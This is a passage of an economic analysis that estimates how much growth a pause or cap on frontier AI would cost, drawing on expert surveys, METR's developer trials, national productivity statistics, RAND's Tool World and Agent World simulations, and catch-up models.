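| 2025–2029, rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Rapid minus slow | 1.3 points | 1.4 points | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Expected gap | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.4 points | 0.6 points |
| 2045–2049, slow | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 2045–2049, moderate | 2.8% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
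| 2045–2049, rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Rapid minus slow | 1.5 points | 2.7 points | 1.8 points | 2.3 points |
| Expected gap | 0.6 points | 1.1 points | 0.4 points | 0.7 points |

The expected gap is the average of the scenarios' growth rates, weighted by the group's average odds, minus the slow forecast. In the economists' forecasts for the late 2040s, that average is 0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.8 + 0.14 × 3.5, or about 2.6%, which is 0.6 points above the slow forecast of 2.0%. A government that shares the economists' odds should use this 0.6-point gap, while one that is sure rapid progress is coming should use the full 1.5 points between the rapid and slow forecasts.

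Even the smaller gaps add up over decades. Karger and colleagues extend the economists' forecasts to 2050 and get a GDP of $54.7 trillion under rapid progress. The same arithmetic gives about $39 trillion under slow progress, which is 29% less. Under the AI experts' forecasts, GDP is 39% lower with slow progress than with rapid progress.

The slow scenario is a reasonable stand-in for a cap near today's level, at least in software. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a task can take a human before a model's success rate falls to half. The blogger Dubach gives METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as 719 minutes, or about 12 hours. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of one-day jobs, and models already do about that well on METR's test tasks, though these are tidier than paid work.

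The match is worse in later decades. The scenarios specify AI's capabilities only for 2030, and respondents were free to assume that it keeps improving afterwards. The gap for the late 2040s is therefore closer to the loss from a delay than to the loss from a ceiling that lasts until 2050, which would probably be larger. Some economists also lowered their forecasts for the rapid scenario to allow for unrest, war or loss of control over AI, so the gap already accounts for part of the risk.

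The survey also included two policies that would directly change the pace of AI. The median economist thought a federal "Manhattan Project" for AI, costing 0.4% of GDP a year, would add 0.2 to 0.3 points to annual growth by 2030, and that a tax of $50 per megawatt-hour on heavy users of electricity for AI would have no effect on growth. The tax is far milder than any proposal to restrain frontier AI, so we can infer little from this estimate about the effect of a cap. But it does suggest that economists think AI could be slowed a little with almost no loss of growth.

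### Do experts disagree about AI or about the economy?

Forecasts vary widely around the medians. Under rapid AI progress, a quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of 10% a year or more in the late 2040s, while the middle half of the economists' forecasts runs from 3.0% to 4.5%. Forecasters could disagree because they expect AI to have different capabilities, or because they expect the same capabilities to have different effects.

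Karger and colleagues separate these explanations with a variance decomposition. Variance measures how widely a set of numbers is spread. Imagine picking a scenario at random according to the forecasters' odds, then a forecaster, then a growth rate from the range that this forecaster considers possible. If Y is growth, R is whether progress is rapid and I is the forecaster, the total variance is

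Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + Var(E[Y | R])

where E means an average. The opening term is each forecaster's own uncertainty about growth once the scenario is known. The middle term is disagreement between forecasters about growth in the same scenario. The last term is the spread that comes from not knowing the scenario, and it splits into forecasters' own uncertainty and their disagreement about the odds. For the economists' GDP forecasts, the shares are:

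| Source of variance | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about the odds of the scenarios | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Disagreement about how AI would affect the economy contributes more than fifty times as much variance as disagreement about how fast AI will progress. Both sources contribute much less than the uncertainty individual economists report.

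The method favours this result because it merges slow and moderate progress, so any disagreement about which of the two is coming counts as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues had to merge them because respondents gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for their overall forecast. A rough check suggests this doesn't matter much. The middle half of economists put the chance of slow progress between 17% and 60%. Their growth forecast for 2025–2029 is only 0.6 points higher under moderate progress than under slow progress, so shifting 43 percentage points of probability from slow to moderate raises expected growth by about 0.26 points. By comparison, the middle half of their forecasts under rapid progress spans 1.6 points.

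Tom Cunningham, who compiled the forecasts of AI insiders and economists mentioned in the last section, reached the opposite conclusion. "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics," he writes in a passage that Karger and colleagues quote. He thinks the two camps differ mainly about how capable future AI will be, and much less about its current effects, how quickly it will spread, or how well its services can replace human ones.

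Cunningham may be right about the most extreme forecasts. Somebody who expects 20% growth probably imagines AI well beyond the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues accept that their sample may miss such people, and they cut off growth rates above 10% when calculating the variance. Respondents could also picture quite different systems when they read "rapid", although their written explanations suggest that most pictured similar ones.

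Within the survey, though, the evidence favours Karger and colleagues. AI experts and economists gave rapid progress nearly the same odds, 16% and 14%, but if it happens, the AI experts forecast growth of 5.3% and the economists 3.5%. A different panel answered a shorter version of the questions in February 2026. Its median economist put the chance of rapid progress at 20% rather than 10%, but still expected growth of 2.5% a year in 2025–2029.

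If this is right, two governments could agree about what the next models will be able to do and still disagree about what they would lose by not building them. Better measurements of AI's effect on output might narrow that disagreement, but better tests of the models wouldn't.

### Trials with software developers

The best-known controlled trials of AI at work come from METR (2026). In the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer than the others (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI was saving them time, and their estimates were off by 40 percentage points on average.

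METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For ten developers who had also been in the first trial, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 newcomers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the trial didn't establish a speed-up for either group.

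METR itself distrusts these numbers and thinks the real gains are probably larger. Many developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which are likely to be the tasks where AI helps most. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

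*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This supports METR's suspicion about the missing tasks, but it can't show how much faster AI would have made them. In a progress report, METR concludes that newer models bring "material acceleration". That is a fair conclusion from the interviews and trial together, but not from the trial alone.

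Workers report much larger gains in surveys. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but might never have built it without AI.

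Even the figures for value are probably too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who know how wrong the developers in the first trial were, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them, and is confident that both exaggerated.

Records of actual use also give only rough estimates of how much AI speeds up work. METR studied transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026 and estimated that the coding agent Claude Code made them 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks they gave it. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on the overall gain, because people give the agent work that suits it. Epoch AI tracked one software repository until June 2026 and also found signs of a gain, but it relied on AI judges to guess how long an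 engineer would have needed without AI.

A few months of experience with agents have probably made these developers faster, by somewhere between the 6% in the trial data and the doubling that workers report. The range is wide even though researchers have studied developers more closely than any other occupation, and the evidence for nearly all other occupations is thinner.

### Firms and national figures

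According to the newsletter rkto, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper from February 2026 reported a survey of 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 90% of firms said AI had not affected their employment or productivity in the previous three years. A quarter of the executives didn't use AI at work, and the rest used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. The survey is better evidence about 2024 than about 2026, because most of those three years came before capable AI agents. Executives also may not know what their staff do with AI.

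The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) notes that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors. But executives have an obvious reason to sound optimistic to investors.

American productivity growth has risen lately, according to official figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Growth over the whole year was 2.4%, which is a better guide because quarterly figures fluctuate. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

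That extra 0.8 points is weak evidence of an effect from AI, although it is close to Aghion and Bunel's central forecast. The faster period began three years before ChatGPT appeared, and 2.3% is barely above the average of 2.2% since 1947. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, written for the Federal Reserve Board, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on national productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI. Goldman Sachs, which rkto also cites, found no meaningful link between AI adoption and productivity across the economy.

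The clearest sign that AI is raising productivity is in the information sector, which includes software companies, where an effect ought to appear early. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that productivity there has grown much faster since generative AI arrived than it did before, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. Timing alone doesn't prove that AI is the cause, and research on jobs shows how easily such patterns mislead. Karger and colleagues describe a study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among young American workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. A study of Denmark found similar falls, but they had no strong link to whether a worker's firm had adopted AI.

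A rough calculation suggests that AI may have raised the level of TFP by about 0.25% to 0.4% in total since 2022. It uses Korinek and colleagues' figures for mid-2026, in which people do 1.4% of all work with AI and are 35% to 57% more productive when they do, and assumes that labour's share of income is 0.6. The Bureau estimated third-quarter productivity growth at 3.6% (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026) and revised it to 4.9% a month later. Because these are annual rates, this routine revision raised the level of output per hour by about 0.3%, which is about as much as AI may have added since 2022.

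### Why large gains on tasks add so little to national output

Much of the gap between large speedups on individual tasks and small gains in national productivity comes from the small share of work that AI speeds up. Suppose a developer works three times as fast with AI but uses it for only a tenth of the job. Work that took 10 hours out of every 100 now takes 3.3, so the whole job takes 93.3 hours and output per hour rises by 7%. If people like this earn 5% of all wages and nobody else uses AI, national productivity gets a one-time increase of about 0.35%.

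The gains grow as more people use AI for more of their work, but this takes time. Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is rising fast, although most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. In Karger's survey, the median economist expects generative AI to assist with 10% of working hours in 2030, up from an estimated 3% in 2024, and with only 24% even if AI progresses rapidly. The time adoption takes probably explains much of why economists can imagine machines that outperform people at most tasks and still forecast growth of 3.3%. In their written answers, they cite electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity noticeably.

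Some people who build AI agree with them. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicts in NPR's 2026 report on the company's scenarios that AI will keep improving very quickly but will reach the economy more slowly than people think.

Reorganisation adds to the delay. When developers write code faster, a company ships products faster only if testing, review and sales keep up. Firms have to change procedures and retrain people, which can make productivity look worse at first. If a company with 100 workers assigns five of them to redesign its operations around AI, it sells roughly 5% less for a while. The redesign is an investment, but national statistics mostly don't count better procedures as an asset. When the redesign starts to work, output rises with no recorded investment to explain it. Economists call this a J-curve, and one economist in Karger's survey expects it to delay AI's effect on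 TFP until closer to 2050.

GDP also misses some benefits because it measures what people pay, not what they gain. Someone who gets sound advice from a free chatbot instead of a lawyer is better off, but GDP falls by the lawyer's fee. METR's respondents said they would give up a median of 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, far more than most subscriptions cost. METR considers this weak evidence, and the benefits of AI at work should eventually appear in output anyway. The missing benefits matter more when estimating what a state would give up, because forgone GDP will understate the loss if future models bring longer lives or better free services.

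### What can today's evidence show about future models?

To estimate what it would give up through restraint, a government needs to know how much the next models would add to what existing ones already provide. A series of trials can help by showing how quickly the effects of AI on productivity grow as models improve. METR's two trials are the closest thing to such a series. Tasks with AI took 1.19 times as long as tasks without it in the first trial, and 0.82 times as long for the returning developers in the second, so the ratio fell by about 31%. In the year to February 2026, according to Dubach's figures, the length of task that leading models could complete rose twelvefold, from 60 minutes to 719. The comparison is crude, because the second trial missed the tasks best suited to AI and mostly used models released before the end of that period. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a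 model with ten times the capability makes people ten times as productive.

This kind of evidence is getting harder to collect because fewer people will agree to work without AI as it becomes more useful. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and trials in which a developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. These all-or-nothing trials would stop developers from keeping particular tasks out of the experiment, but might put off even more volunteers.

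Expert surveys are the only evidence here that directly addresses AI models nobody has built yet, but they rest entirely on judgement. Karger and colleagues suspect that respondents kept their forecasts too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently beside the questions. Nobody has a record of forecasting what happens when machines surpass people at most tasks, so a superforecaster's success in predicting elections or wars may not carry over.

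For 2025–2029, the median economist expects output per hour to grow by 2.0% a year under slow AI progress, 2.5% under moderate progress and 3.2% under rapid progress. The latest annual national figure, 2.4%, is closest to the moderate forecast, but it can't rule out the others because it covers only one year and the Bureau is still revising it. Several more years of data would probably be enough to tell 2.0% from 3.2%. A government that has to decide about restraint before then will rely mostly on forecasts.

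## How much of the growth would a pause or cap take away?

Most growth forecasts estimate the effect of AI as a whole. A pause or cap would block future models while existing ones kept spreading, so a direct estimate has to count only the growth that the blocked models would have added. Few people have tried to make one. Guthmann (2026) had seen no great analysis of the question and asked an online forum, in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, how much growth a halt to frontier training would take away over one year, five years or longer. Guthmann noted that during a halt developers could still fine-tune existing models (train them a little further for particular jobs), write better software around them and run them more cheaply, and companies could reorganise their work to suit them.

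### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

The most thorough attempt comes from the research organisation RAND. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compares two imaginary economies between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only ever assists people. In Agent World, AI systems do any job at least as well as a person, without supervision, and can make copies of themselves. Output in Agent World is

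Y = K^0.35 × [A × (H + ωN)]^0.65

where K is capital, A is technology, H is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents and ω is how many workers each agent is worth. In Tool World N is zero, so the workforce grows only as fast as the population. In Agent World, society spends part of its output on computing hardware, the hardware runs agents, and the agents produce more output, which pays for more hardware. Agents also join the researchers who raise A. From a "takeoff year" between 2026 and 2030, falling hardware prices can make the number of agents grow faster than the stock of hardware.

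Nobody knows the right values for most of these inputs, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In these simulations, an agent is worth 1 to 10 workers, or 1 to 20 researchers, and spending on computing hardware ranges from 0.3% to 10% of GDP. The number of agents that a given amount of computing power can run varies a thousandfold and explains more of the variation in the results than any other input.

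| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean growth a year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth a year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean GDP in 2045, compared with no AI | 1 | 1.03 times | 3.68 times |

The mean difference in annual growth between the two worlds is 3.8 percentage points, and the median is 2.6. In about 2% of the simulations, Tool World grows slightly faster because agents are inefficient and hardware is scarce.

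Sytsma then estimates how large a benefit outside the model, such as greater safety, would make up for choosing Tool World. At a discount rate of 8%, twenty years of Tool World output have a present value of roughly 12 times GDP in 2025. A planner with little aversion to risk would need a benefit worth 23% of that, or 2.8 years of GDP. A very risk-averse planner would need only 10%, or 1.2 years, because they give little weight to the simulations with very high growth. If the difference in growth persists after 2045, the range rises to 2.4 to 7.7 years of GDP.

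Sytsma also estimates the cost of delay. In the median simulation, bringing the takeoff year forward by one year is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP, or about 5% of annual GDP per month. For the United States, that is $1.4 trillion a month. The estimate is very uncertain, with the middle 90% of simulations ranging from 0.2 to 3.8 years of GDP.

### How well do the two worlds fit a cap?

A few extreme simulations raise the averages. Mean GDP in 2045 is about 3.6 times as large in Agent World as in Tool World, but an economy that grew at the median rate of 4.6% for twenty years would be about 1.65 times as large as one that grew at 2.0%. Even the mean growth rates give a ratio of 2.1. The rest of the gap comes from simulations in which output ends up several orders of magnitude higher, and Sytsma recommends caution about those.

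Agent World also assumes that people solve the safety problems, that displaced workers move smoothly into other roles, and that agents can replace human workers perfectly. The last assumption removes the bottlenecks that usually stop explosive growth in economists' models. Sytsma chose these assumptions to find an upper bound.

Tool World is a poor match for a cap at today's level because its AI raises output only by helping researchers find new ideas. If a lawyer drafts contracts twice as fast with AI, the time saved adds nothing to GDP in this model, which helps to explain why AI raises output by only 3% over twenty years. People already hand whole tasks to existing AI, and they could continue to do so under a cap. A capped state would therefore keep some of the growth that separates the two worlds.

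But a pause or cap would probably forfeit the largest gains in the model. Agents hardly raise growth when they make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but when they make up 90% or more, annual growth by 2045 is over 25 percentage points higher in Agent World than in Tool World. Existing AI models can't replace nearly all researchers, and the proposals for restraint aim to stop or slow the development of models that could.

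### The price of a month's delay

The $1.4 trillion a month is too high because of how Sytsma calculates it. The method takes a finished Agent World simulation and adds up each year's rise in output, from just before takeoff to 2045:

Value of one year = sum of (Y in year z + 1 − Y in year z) / 1.08^(z − 2025)

This is what the economy would gain if it reached every later year's output one year early. It includes all growth on the path, even growth unrelated to AI.

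About 0.2 of the 0.6 would appear even in an economy without AI. If output grows by 1.8% a year and the sum starts just before 2028, the middle of Sytsma's range for takeoff, the result is 0.018 × [(1.018/1.08)^2 + ... + (1.018/1.08)^19], or about 0.18. Starting dates from 2026 to 2030 give 0.15 to 0.22.

The same calculation with growth of 4.6% gives 0.60 of a year's GDP, which matches Sytsma's median. If a one-year delay reduces that year's growth from 4.6% to 2.0%, the economy loses 2.6 of the 4.6 points, so the delay costs about 0.34 of a year's GDP. That is nearly 3% of GDP, or $0.8 trillion, per month of delay. This is still a very large loss, and it still assumes that the economy does not catch up before 2045.

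The true figure within the model could be lower. Sytsma didn't rerun the simulations with a later takeoff year. In Agent World, agents can work and do research before takeoff, and takeoff only lets their numbers grow faster, so delaying it might change output less than the formula implies. The sensitivity analysis also suggests this, since three other inputs matter much more than the takeoff year.

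Sytsma also combines the two results into a break-even point. If the safety benefits needed to justify Tool World are worth 1.2 years of GDP, and each month of delay costs 5% of GDP, then safety measures stop being worthwhile once they delay agents by about 24 months. These figures don't belong in the same calculation. The 1.2 years of GDP is what a very risk-averse planner would require to give up agents until 2045, while the 5% comes from a median that ignores risk aversion and includes ordinary growth. Using the least risk-averse planner's 2.8 years instead raises the break-even point to 56 months, and also excluding ordinary growth raises it to more than eight years.

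At the median growth rates, a two-year delay costs about 0.7 of a year's GDP by 2045, while going without agents for all twenty years costs about 3 years' GDP. The 24-month break-even also implies that these two costs are equal, so it should play no part in a decision about restraint.

Even if the monthly estimate is correct, the total loss depends on how long a pause delays powerful AI, which may be shorter or longer than the pause itself. Lifland expects that postponing one training run by six weeks would delay powerful AI by only two or three days. At $1.4 trillion a month, that would cost about $0.1 trillion, whereas a full six-week delay would cost $1.9 trillion. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland expects this wait to delay AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks if it applies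 throughout the period of fastest progress.

### An investor's estimate of a two-year pause

In May 2026 the investor Peter McCluskey estimated the financial cost of a two-year pause on the blog Bayesian Investor, partly out of concern for personal investments and partly to predict how much political opposition a pause would meet. In this scenario, an international agency enforces limits from the start of 2028, set at roughly the level of the best AI released in 2026. Progress in AI capabilities falls to a fifth of its unrestrained pace, and spending on training falls by 90%. The table shows projected revenue for the fast-growing part of the AI industry, in trillions of dollars.

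| Year | No pause | Pause | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 2028 | 1.52 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 2029 | 2.43 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 2030 | 3.84 | 1.67 | 2.17 |
| 2035 | 32.42 | 7.39 | 25.03 |
| 2040 | 200.55 | 25.97 | 174.57 |

The present value of the lost revenue is $112 trillion. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, immediately falls 27.8% and is still down 17.6% a year later.

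Very little of this loss comes from the pause itself. Before discounting, the two pause years account for $1.8 trillion of a total difference of about $543 trillion by 2040. McCluskey assumes that regulation holds AI progress to half its unrestrained rate after the pause, so the estimate covers a two-year pause followed by a decade of pacing. This helps explain why the length of the pause hardly matters in the model. The immediate fall in the S&P 500 is 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year one. If revenue grew after 2029 at the same yearly rates as without a pause, the total difference by 2040 would be about $325 trillion.

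That is still enormous, because McCluskey assumes that GDP growth would otherwise reach 30% a year by 2040. The post describes this as more a guess about what markets will believe in 2028 than a forecast. Revenue also differs from GDP because it includes what AI companies spend on supplies and what customers would otherwise have spent elsewhere. The model's "implied" loss of $840 trillion in the AI sector's market value is plainly unusable, since the model values all the companies it covers at $72 trillion before the pause.

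The $112 trillion is best read as what a slow decade would lose if you expect explosive growth otherwise. The post's projections for the pause years are more informative. Even with training almost stopped, AI revenue nearly doubles between 2028 and 2030, partly because developers who can't train new models sell their computing power to customers more cheaply.

### Unused capability in existing models

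How much growth a state loses depends heavily on how much value it has yet to get from the models it already has. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI systems can do and the value people actually get from them. Fortune (2026) reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, found the idea coming up repeatedly at that year's World Economic Forum in Davos. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) adds that the largest economic gains from steam engines and semiconductors came from wide everyday use rather than invention alone. OpenAI has an interest in persuading people to use its products more, but the evidence on adoption supports its claim of an overhang, since most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

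Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) quantifies this unused value. The researchers had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI. The average was about 90 minutes, and Claude shortened the work by about 80%. Extending these savings to the whole economy suggests that late-2025 models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for a decade, leaving productivity about 20% higher. By comparison, AI in Sytsma's Tool World adds 3% to output over twenty years.

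The 1.8-point estimate is probably too high. Claude estimated its own time savings on tasks that people had chosen to give it, and the calculation doesn't account for how quickly people adopt AI. Still, the models of November 2025 are well behind the frontier, so a cap agreed now would leave more capable models in use than the ones Anthropic studied.

A more cautious calculation uses Korinek and colleagues' figures for mid-2026, when AI could help with 14% of tasks and people used it for a tenth of the work on them. If the models never improved but that share rose to 40%, as in their substantial scenario for 2030, people would do 5.6% of all work with AI. With a productivity gain of 57% on that work and a labour share of 0.6, TFP would be about 1.5% higher than without AI, compared with about 0.4% in mid-2026. In the full substantial scenario, where better models can help with 30% of tasks,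 the gain is about 3%. Wider use of existing models could therefore deliver nearly half of that gain.

That share is based on the assumption that firms would adopt capped models as readily as improving ones. Some companies are probably waiting for AI to become reliable enough for their work, and under a cap they might wait indefinitely. Others might adopt AI sooner, because they could redesign their operations around a model without expecting a better one to replace it within months. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

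### Catching up after a pause

A pause may also delay later models by less than its own length. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out the difference for a company that stops developing stronger models while the world's stock of chips continues to grow. When research resumes, the company has more computing power than it had at the start, so it passes each later stage faster than it would have done without the pause. If the pause comes at the start of the period Gan studies, the final delay is

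(1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γδ) − 1) × e^(−γT)]

Here δ is the length of the pause, T is how long development would have taken without it, and γ is how fast research capacity grows. In Gan's main scenario, T is 18 months, the time it takes to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Computing power doubles every six months, but quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so γ is about 0.058 a month.

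A 12-month pause then delays the final stage by only 5.2 months, and the formula gives a delay of 12.5 months for a 24-month pause. If computing power doubled once a year instead, with T unchanged, the 24-month pause would delay that stage by about 16 months. If computing power stopped growing altogether, the company would make up none of the lost time.

It therefore matters whether chips would keep arriving during a pause, and Gan and McCluskey make opposite assumptions about this. Gan assumes that the stock of computing power grows whatever the regulator does. McCluskey expects the pause to wipe out most spending on training and about half the market value of semiconductor companies, which would surely slow the building of new data centres. A short pause with a known end date looks closer to Gan's assumption, and an open-ended one closer to McCluskey's.

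Gan cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to very rapid progress once the agreement ended. The same build-up of chips that allows fast catch-up, and so limits the growth lost to a pause, could undo some of the safety the pause was meant to provide.

Gan also estimates what customers would lose under a policy that puts safety research first. The company spends all its computing power on safety for several months, then follows its original development schedule with a delay. In the version that meets Gan's safety limit with the smallest loss, the safety phase lasts 7.5 months, and customers lose 4.1% of the value of AI services over five years. In a more cautious version, which gives all spare computing power to safety for 30 months, they lose 13%. These percentages depend heavily on the time horizon. Over two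 years, customers lose about half of the value in the first version and all of it in the second. Customers could lose less under an ordinary pause, because the proposals for restraint don't require companies to stop serving them.

### Losses that catch-up doesn't repair

Even a small reduction in growth is expensive if the economy never makes up the loss. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, Clancy estimates the value of a small gain instead, with American income per person growing by 2.1% rather than 2% for a single year. The extra 0.1% is $90 per person, or about $31 billion a year for 340 million people. Because the gain recurs every year, it totals $765 billion over the 25 working years that the average American has left.

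Clancy also counts a gain in health. American life expectancy has long risen by about 0.1 years each year, and speeding up progress by the same proportion would add another 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. At $282,000 for a year of life, the lowest value that the US health department uses, the gain is worth $479 billion. The total is about $1.2 trillion, and a fuller model that includes discounting gives the same total.

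The same calculation can be reversed to estimate the cost of a pause with no catch-up afterwards. Economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues expect growth to be about half a percentage point lower if AI progress stays slow. Losing that much growth for two years is ten times Clancy's change, so it would cost about $12 trillion, or 40% of a year's GDP. About two-fifths of that is the value of lost health.

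The loss from delayed medicine could be far larger if AI speeds up medical research more than it speeds up the economy. Suppose future models would double the rate at which life expectancy rises, adding another 0.1 years each year. If medicine never made up a two-year delay, Americans would lose an average of 0.2 years of life each. At Clancy's value for a year of life, that comes to $19 trillion. The doubling is only an illustration, and laboratory work and clinical trials may limit what any model can achieve. If medicine caught up later, the loss would fall mainly on people who died during the delay.

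### A two-year pause, worked through

The two cases below apply these ideas to a $30 trillion economy, about the size of the United States'. In both, existing models stay in use, and future models would raise growth for ten years. The pause delays those ten years but doesn't shorten them. Both cases assume that other countries pause too and that the discount rate is 5%. The figures leave out health, damage from AI and any market crash.

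In the low case, AI adds half a percentage point a year to growth, as the surveyed economists expect. Computing power continues to grow, so AI ends up about a year behind schedule instead of two. At the end of the pause, output is 1% lower than it would have been without one. The gap halves by the fourth year and closes in the eleventh, once the paused economy has had its full ten years of extra growth.

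In the high case, future models would raise growth to 10% a year, the lower of the two rates Amodei has said AI could bring. Existing models alone would bring growth of 3%. Investors would stop adding computing power when the pause began, and AI would stay a full two years behind.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Growth with existing models only | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Growth for ten years with future models | 2.5% | 10% |
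| Final delay to AI | About 1 year | 2 years |
| Output at the end of the pause, against the unrestrained path | 1% lower | 12% lower |
| Output after ten years | 0.5% lower | 12% lower |
| Gap closes in | Year 11 | Year 12 |
| Present value of the loss | $1.5 trillion | $49 trillion |
| Share of one year's GDP | 5% | 164% |
| Loss over 20 years if the gap at the end of the pause never narrows | $4.5 trillion | $99 trillion |

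Most of the difference between the cases comes from the growth forecast. If computing power kept growing in the high case as it does in the low one, the loss would still be about $28 trillion. The discount rate matters less than in the earlier examples because both economies eventually catch up. The high-case loss falls only to $41 trillion at Sytsma's 8% rate.

The low case is easier to believe than the high one, which assumes a decade of growth at a rate most economists consider very unlikely. A reasonable middle estimate assumes growth of 4.5% with future models and 2.5% without them, and the same catch-up as the low case. This gives a loss of about $6 trillion, or a fifth of a year's GDP. Delayed medical advances could easily add more than that, and they are the part of the loss that economists have studied least.

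A cap takes away more growth than a pause, which only postpones it. After ten years under a cap, output would be about 5% lower than without it in the low case and 48% lower in the high case. The gap would not close until governments raised the cap or people found another source of growth.

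## What do markets and investment figures say a slowdown would cost?

When companies cut back on building data centres, builders and equipment makers lose orders, and households spend less if share prices fall. The worked cases in the last section left out these losses, which would appear in official statistics within months. The larger loss, from having less capable AI, would build up over years. Reports that AI drives some share of American growth usually refer to spending on AI, so they help a government estimate the short-run loss but are almost no use for estimating the long-run one.

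### AI investment in the national accounts

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. The whole economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, revised up from a first estimate of 3.4%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision partly to stronger investment in AI and software. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reported that even in the first estimate, investment in information-processing equipment was growing at an annual rate of 37.4%.

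Most of that equipment comes from abroad, which matters because of how statisticians calculate GDP:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a data centre, of which $750 million goes on foreign chips and servers and $250 million on American builders. Investment rises by $1 billion and imports rise by $750 million, so GDP rises by $250 million. Subtracting imports only removes the foreign production already counted in investment.

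Imported AI equipment enters the calculation of American GDP twice: it is subtracted as an import and added as investment. The economist Menzie Chinn compares the two entries in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) and finds them about equal, so they nearly cancel out. Chinn's comparison leaves out the construction of data centres, which is mostly domestic. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) reports an estimate that these imports took about 1.5 percentage points off American growth in the third quarter, and concludes that AI spending is holding the economy back, but that conclusion omits the matching investment.

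Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates the data-centre boom's net effect on GDP with FRB/US, the Federal Reserve staff's forecasting model. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes on imports, including about 90% of the spending on computers and 10% of the spending on construction. That leaves about 0.3% of GDP in domestic production, and in the model GDP is also about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the boom. Adding the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to 0.6%.

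Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo gives a larger estimate, crediting AI investment with about 1.3 percentage points of recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). His figure is hard to reconcile with Furman's result unless it counts spending before subtracting imports. The figure net of imports is the right one for estimating the cost of a slowdown, since American output doesn't fall when a company cancels an order for Taiwanese chips.

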